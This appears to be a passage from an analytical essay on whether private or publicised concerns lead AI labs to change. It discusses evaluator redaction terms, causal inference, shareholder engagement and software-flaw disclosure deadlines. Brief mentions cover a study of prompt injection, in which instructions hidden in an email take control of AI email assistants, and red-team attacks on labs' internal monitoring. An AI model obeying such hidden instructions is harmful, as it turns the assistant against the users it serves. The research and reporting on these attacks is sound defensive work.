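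### Who can withhold what

The agreements differ most in how much the company can keep out of an evaluator's report.

| Agreement | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts for testing before release, as of November 2025 | Anything, since publication needs its written approval; results from unreleased models count as confidential | Publish what OpenAI approves |
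| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model designs | Publish without a veto, and say whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
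| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and give its full findings to a board safety committee |

OpenAI can also ask its embedded evaluators to delay publication. If Transluce disagrees with a redaction or a refusal of access, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee gets the unredacted report in any case, so people with authority over the company will see any findings removed from the public version.

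For an employee with a concern, the rules on conversations may matter more than the rules on redaction. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A person who fears their manager's reaction is unlikely to use such a channel. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over which complaints reach the public.

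Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people who weren't on the list, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thought the evaluators were well chosen and was glad that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily. But he concluded that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised in September.

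### How much Anthropic redacted

Anthropic's terms look more generous, but METR's first major report after the October announcement still left out a great deal. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the one announced three weeks earlier, which covered only narrow categories. It is unclear whether the assessment came under the new terms or an older agreement.

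METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models from mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that can publish this has some independence, though readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

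On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". The concern about speeding up other developers is a stronger reason for secrecy here than in most cases, because a faster race between developers is one of the dangers METR was trying to assess.

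It is a weaker reason for refusing to show the report to a few legislators in confidence. Byrne (2026) made that point the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Public letters from a parliamentary committee have so far obtained no more of the evidence than METR was allowed to publish.

### How private these cases were

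None of these cases was as private as an employee's conversation with a manager. The labs had invited the criticism, and usually both sides expected to publish something about it. Even a lab that could withhold approval knew that the evaluator might eventually make its requests public, which may have made some of them harder to ignore.

Companies announce private criticism when they have acted on it, so their announcements overstate how often it works, which is the opposite of the bias in the publicised disputes. METR's account of the 17 recommendations is unusually valuable because it records successes and refusals from the same review. Two other METR projects may have been equally productive, but they provide less evidence of how labs respond. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. Later that year, a METR employee and someone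 from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same to OpenAI's. According to METR, both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, but a case of this kind also requires evidence that the company made changes in response.

Google and Meta have also accepted private assessment, joining OpenAI and Anthropic in a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. In the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Google and Meta had both refused their staff's requests on other matters, so a lab's openness to evaluators is a poor guide to how it treats its employees' objections.

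### Technical fixes and changes of policy

The evaluators' requests were very different from those made in the publicised disputes. METR wanted OpenAI to rerun tests and add data, and the government institutes wanted both companies to close security holes. An engineer can do this work in days or weeks, without anyone giving up a contract or admitting to a broken promise. OpenAI had limited METR to what it could do in 14 business days, which excluded most larger requests before the review began.

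Google DeepMind's staff, by contrast, wanted the company to turn away military customers, and OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted a large share of its computing power. Those requests might have failed through any channel, and publicity did little to help either. The private list of requests to Anthropic also consisted mostly of disclosures and commitments. Comparing the evaluators' success rate with that of the disputes doesn't show that private criticism works better, because the evaluators had easier requests and the labs had asked to hear them.

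The division between technical and policy requests has exceptions. Meta's staff got the company to change who could use a product, and OpenAI's new whistleblowing policy at least partly met most of AIWI's private recommendations, though AIWI was also campaigning in public. But METR's request for OpenAI's risk thresholds came closest to the demands in the public disputes, because disclosing them would have let outsiders hold the company to a fixed standard. OpenAI did not disclose them, even though it had a working relationship with METR, had invited its advice and had already adopted about half of it.

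## How far the cases can show that publicity caused the change

In most of the nine cases, the company changed something after a concern became public. Some of those changes may have been coming anyway, and close study of a single case can only partly establish whether publicity caused them. The cases also can't show how often labs resolve concerns that never become public, and more detail about publicised cases wouldn't help with that.

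### Two worlds with the same public record

In each of two hypothetical worlds, people raise 100 concerns privately with AI labs. The labs settle 60 of them in the responsive world and 5 in the unresponsive one, and refuse the rest. In both worlds, ten of the people the labs refused go to the press, and the labs then act on eight of those ten concerns.

| | Responsive world | Unresponsive world | Can the public see it? |
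|---|---|---|---|
| Labs settle the concern privately | 60 | 5 | Rarely |
| Labs refuse, and nobody goes public | 30 | 85 | Rarely |
| Labs refuse, and the press reports it | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Labs act after the press report | 8 | 8 | Yes |

A newspaper reader in either world sees ten refusals, eight of which the labs reversed after exposure, and might well conclude that labs usually need publicity before they act. This is roughly right in the unresponsive world, where publicity came before 8 of the 13 changes the labs made, but badly wrong in the responsive world, where the labs made 60 of their 68 changes before anyone outside had heard of the problem.

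More publicised cases would not help the reader tell the responsive world from the unresponsive one, since even a hundred more would look the same in both. A random sample of ten private concerns would nearly always be enough, because the labs would have settled about six of them in the responsive world and none or one in the unresponsive world. The way the nine real cases came to light, through leaks, lawsuits and people angry enough to go public, is therefore a bigger problem than their small number.

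The eight successes out of ten are also weak evidence of what publicity would do for the other refused concerns. People tend to go to the press with complaints that reporters will want to print, which are probably the ones that embarrass a company most. Stories that lead to nothing are easier to forget, so an outsider listing publicised concerns would probably miss some of the failures.

When outsiders can't see the concerns that labs settle, labs look worse than they are, but unseen refusals have the opposite effect. Some refusals stay hidden because of contracts such as OpenAI's exit agreements, and others because the employee still works at the lab or accepted the answer and moved on. Labs also announce some of the private requests they have granted, so fewer successes are missing from the record. Nobody knows whether more refusals or more successes are hidden, so it would be a mistake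 to assume that labs are better than the headlines suggest.

### What would have happened anyway

The two worlds leave out what the labs would have done about the eight publicised concerns if nobody had publicised them. Sometimes a change is already under way, as OpenAI said of its exit paperwork, and publicity may affect only the date. If a company meant to fix something in June and a news story makes it act in May, publicity brought the fix forward by a month, which can matter a great deal to someone who has seven days to sign a contract. But an outsider would see the same events if the company had never meant to act.

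Several causes can also act together. If it took both the Tumbler Ridge deaths and the press report to make ministers put pressure on OpenAI, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the result was due to each. Meta's suspension of teenagers' access to its AI characters may instead have had more causes than it needed. The possible causes include the coming trials, a competitor's ban and the unfinished controls. If any two of these would have been enough, removing any one would have changed nothing, but it would be odd to say that none of them mattered.

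The hardest problem is that private talks may succeed because disclosure is possible. Meta restricted its assistant for teen accounts after The Wall Street Journal had shared its findings but before the story ran. Because Meta knew the story was coming, the order of events alone can't show that private criticism was enough. In the responsive world, too, some of the 60 private settlements may depend on a free press, since the labs might refuse more often if they were certain that nothing would leak. A high rate of private success is therefore poor evidence that publicity is unimportant, because the threat of publicity may have caused those successes.

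### Tests for a single case

Political scientists use process tracing to judge what caused a single event. The researcher works out what evidence each possible cause should have left behind, then looks for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for such evidence.

- **Hoop test:** Evidence that must exist if the explanation is right. Failing this test rules the explanation out, but passing it proves little. Oliver Habryka's comment fails as an explanation for Anthropic's new severance templates, because Anthropic says it began revising them a month earlier.
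- **Smoking-gun test:** Evidence that would be very surprising unless the explanation were right. Finding it nearly proves the case, while not finding it only weakens the case a little. When Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit, Brad Smith credited the Guardian with information that the company could not get for itself.
- **Straw-in-the-wind test:** Evidence that tips the balance slightly. Anthropic's bug bounty appeared soon after Zach Stein-Perlman publicly asked for one, but Anthropic had promised it a year before.
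- **Doubly decisive test:** Evidence that confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. For OpenAI's release of its former staff, dated plans from before the first news story might do this, and nobody has published any.

Collier stresses that all this depends on describing each step accurately. A hoop test about the order of events needs dates, which companies often withhold, as OpenAI did with the date it loosened its criteria for telling the police.

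Collier also warns against using the four categories rigidly. In a 2019 addendum, he points to later work that treats the strength of evidence as a matter of degree, using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. For example, Microsoft blocked several Copilot Designer prompts two days after the press report, which Shane Jones's private complaints had not led it to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that Microsoft had a 5% chance of blocking them in any two-day period without publicity, and an 80% chance in the two days after a news story. The blocking is then 16 times as likely if publicity made the difference as if it didn't. Someone who first thought both explanations equally likely should now be about 94% sure that publicity made the difference.

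Meta announced parental controls about two months after Reuters published Meta's internal chatbot rules. Over a period that long, the chance of an announcement might have been 50% without the publicity and 80% with it. Someone who started out 50% sure that the publicity had caused the change would then be only about 62% sure.

Quick changes are therefore much easier to credit to publicity than slow ones. They also tend to be small, like a few blocked words or a deleted passage, because large changes take time to plan. So the cases give better evidence that publicity causes minor corrections than that it causes major reforms, even if it causes both.

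The addendum also draws on work by Sherry Zaks to point out that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. Evidence that staff protests at Microsoft kept attention on the subject does not weaken the case that the Guardian's reporting contributed to the change. The tests are better at ruling individual causes in or out than at showing how much each remaining cause contributed.

### Shareholders who write privately

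In some other fields, researchers have been able to count private failures as well as private successes, for example by obtaining one organisation's complete correspondence. *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations* (Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach, 1998) uses letters between TIAA-CREF, a large American pension fund, and 45 companies it contacted about corporate governance between 1992 and 1996. The fund reached agreement with the company more than 95% of the time, and in more than 70% of cases it did so without a shareholder vote on the proposal. The researchers checked independently and found that at least 87% of the companies had acted on what they agreed.

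A much larger study found far less success. *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, follows a big institutional investor that pressed 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance matters from 1999 to 2009. It groups the investor's approaches into 2,152 sequences, each made up of repeated contacts with one company about one matter. The paper reports that companies made the requested change in 18% of all sequences, 24% of those about governance and 13% of those about environmental and social matters.

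Differences in what was requested must explain some of the gap between 95% and 18%, but not all of it, because even the governance requests in the larger study failed three times out of four. TIAA-CREF approached only a few dozen companies, so it could choose them carefully and persist. It could also put a proposal to a vote, and a company that expects to lose a public vote has good reason to settle first. The success rate of private pressure depends on who is asking, what they ask for, and what they can do if the company refuses, so it seems that neither figure can be carried over to AI labs.

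Neither study compares private pressure with public pressure. In the larger one, companies with a reputation to protect were more likely to do what the investor privately asked, and reputation mattered more for environmental and social requests than for governance requests. The investor was also more successful when it worked with other investors or interested groups. Both findings fit the idea that companies agree to private requests partly because they are thinking about what might become public. They also fit more ordinary explanations, such as that companies with well-known brands have more money to spend on improvements.

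Successful sequences took two or three contacts on average, and half took longer than a year. By that standard, someone who writes to an AI lab once and hears nothing for a month has learned little so far about whether the lab will act. A reporter who checked halfway through the Meta safety staff's long campaign over user-made chatbots would have recorded a refusal.

### Software flaws and deadlines

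Software security is a closer comparison, because people who find flaws have argued for decades about when to publish them. They now usually tell the software's maker privately and give it a fixed period, often 90 days, to release a fix. They then publish the details whether or not the maker has acted.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues compared how fast companies fixed publicly known flaws with how fast they fixed flaws reported only to them, and concluded that public disclosure sped up fixes.

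Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In its simple chart, public flaws stayed unfixed for longer than private ones. The blog's explanation is that people who find a very dangerous flaw tend to report it privately, and companies hurry to fix such flaws. The two groups of flaws were therefore different to begin with, and comparing them directly could mislead a reader into thinking that publicity slows companies down.

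The blog's reanalysis is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. Its chart conflicts with one in the original paper. After adjustment for severity and other factors, its estimate is that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to fix. But in the kind of statistical model used, the published coefficients would normally mean that these flaws were fixed faster, so the estimate is weak evidence either way.

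The record of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, comes closer to a before-and-after test. For more than a decade, its researchers had reported flaws privately and let the software's maker decide when to publish them. Google Project Zero (2019), a page last updated in July 2025, reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team then adopted a 90-day deadline, and by July 2025 companies had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. From February 2015, the team also allowed 14 more days if a fix was nearly ready. Of 1,927 flaws since then, companies fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 in the extra 14 days, while 60 became public without a fix.

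These totals leave out flaws that the company declined to fix, which Project Zero publishes under a separate label. The omission makes little difference. Schoen (2022) found that companies had fixed 351 (93.4%) of the 376 flaws reported from 2019 to 2021 and refused to fix 14. He cautioned that the figures depend partly on which products the researchers chose to examine.

The before-and-after comparison is weak because Project Zero gives no comparable count for the period before its deadlines. Companies also took security more seriously over time, with or without deadlines. The team's most specific comparison is that one company's responses to flaws in the same product became 40% faster over seven years. It also acknowledges that some companies put its reports ahead of others that came with no deadline. If so, part of the gain came from making quieter people with equally serious reports wait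 longer. The same could happen at an AI lab that rushes to deal with whatever is in the news.

Still, the deadline probably does have an effect, and it shows how the success of a private report can depend on the prospect of publicity. In about 19 cases out of 20, the company fixed the flaw before the details came out. Counting these as private successes would overlook the pressure the deadline put on the company.

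More recent figures suggest that companies often use most of the time they get. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sampled 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives companies 120 days to release a fix. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

They also found that the share of reports that led to a fix varied widely with how the reports reached the people responsible. The researchers class reports from Google's AI system Big Sleep as carefully selected, and 82 of its 87 led to a fix. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports of flaws found by its models directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165, or 5%. When a firm reviewed the reports first, the rate was 25%. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in the age, severity and validity of their reports, so the route alone can't explain the gap.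 Maintainers have also had less time to act on recent reports.

Even with those cautions, the figures suggest that one cause of inaction is that people receive more reports than they can handle, which has little to do with bad faith. Overload is a better excuse for volunteers who maintain free software than for a large company.

### Private reports of flaws in AI systems

Research on AI systems has looked more at the channels for reporting flaws than at what companies do with the reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies mostly accepted reports of conventional security problems, while harmful output was in scope 45% of the time and hallucination, in which a model makes things up, 17%. But most public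 incidents involving AI concern this sort of content, such as the violent and sexual pictures that Jones complained about and ChatGPT's flattery.

A policy that excludes a type of complaint can hide a refusal, because the company never agreed to consider the complaint. It also gives people a reason to skip private reporting. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. They found that many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. They partly blame this confusion for the number of people who post jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its safety rules) straight to social media. Such posts are not evidence that private reporting fails, because the people who wrote them had not tried it.

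The people who receive reports told the researchers that, in deciding what to deal with first, it was critical to know whether the reporter had gone public or was about to. Of the 12 systems, only those run by Google and CERT, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, asked for this information. So by the recipients' own account, publicity affects how quickly they act. Embarrassment may not be the reason, because attackers can use a flaw once it is public, and a company that cared only about its users would also deal with it first. That reasoning doesn't apply to a complaint about an exit contract, because making the complaint public doesn't put anyone in more danger.

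Few counts exist of how AI companies respond to private reports, and the two best each follow a single kind of flaw. One is *Whisper Leak* (2025), which covers a way to infer what people are discussing with a chatbot from patterns in the encrypted traffic. Its researchers privately told 28 providers of language models about the flaw in June 2025 and held back publication until November. The paper names four that had fixed the problem by then: OpenAI and xAI in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined, for various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated messages.

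At least two of the companies in the nine cases therefore acted on a private report within a few months. That is further evidence against the strong form of the claim, although those companies probably expected a paper to be published. The companies that declined or kept silent presumably expected one too, so the prospect of publication was not enough to make them act. Some may have reasonably judged that the risk was too small to justify acting.

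*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) got a worse response, from less prominent companies. Its researchers found that attackers could take control of AI email assistants by hiding instructions in a message, and reported this to 67 suppliers, mostly makers of small applications. Twenty-two acknowledged the problem, including all four suppliers of the underlying frameworks but only 18 of the 63 application makers. The flaws remained unfixed when the paper came out, so counting replies alone would give these companies too much credit.

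Neither paper covers concerns raised by a lab's own staff. No lab appears to have published how many concerns its employees bring to it in a year and how many lead to a change. With those figures, one could tell whether labs generally act on concerns raised privately.

### What carries over to AI labs

We can't infer from Project Zero's 95% figure how labs would respond to most of the requests in the nine cases, because its reports, like most of the outside evaluators' requests to labs, called for technical fixes rather than changes of policy. The 13% success rate for environmental and social requests to companies is probably a better guide, since many of those also ask a company to give something up. But investors can vote and sell their shares, which gives them more leverage than an engineer who objects to a contract and can only stay or leave.

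Staff also can't threaten disclosure as safely as a security researcher can. Google's Project Zero researchers publish under a policy their employer supports. An OpenAI employee who gave the company 90 days and then went to a newspaper would commit misconduct under its rules. If deadlines work because the threat is believable, private concerns from staff should succeed less often than reports from outsiders, even when the lab thinks equally well of both. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are in between, since they can publish, subject to redactions.

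Project Zero's record-keeping would be easier to copy than its threat. In July 2025 it began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the company that received the report, the product concerned and the date the deadline expires, but withholds the technical details (Willis, 2025). An independent body could do something similar for AI labs by logging each concern on the day somebody raises it and later recording what the lab did. It would need to protect employees' names, and in a small team even the subject of a complaint might identify someone.

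Such a log would include the concerns that labs settle quietly as well as the ones they refuse, because each entry would be made before anyone knew the outcome. It couldn't measure how labs behave in complete privacy, though, because a lab that knew about the log might act differently.
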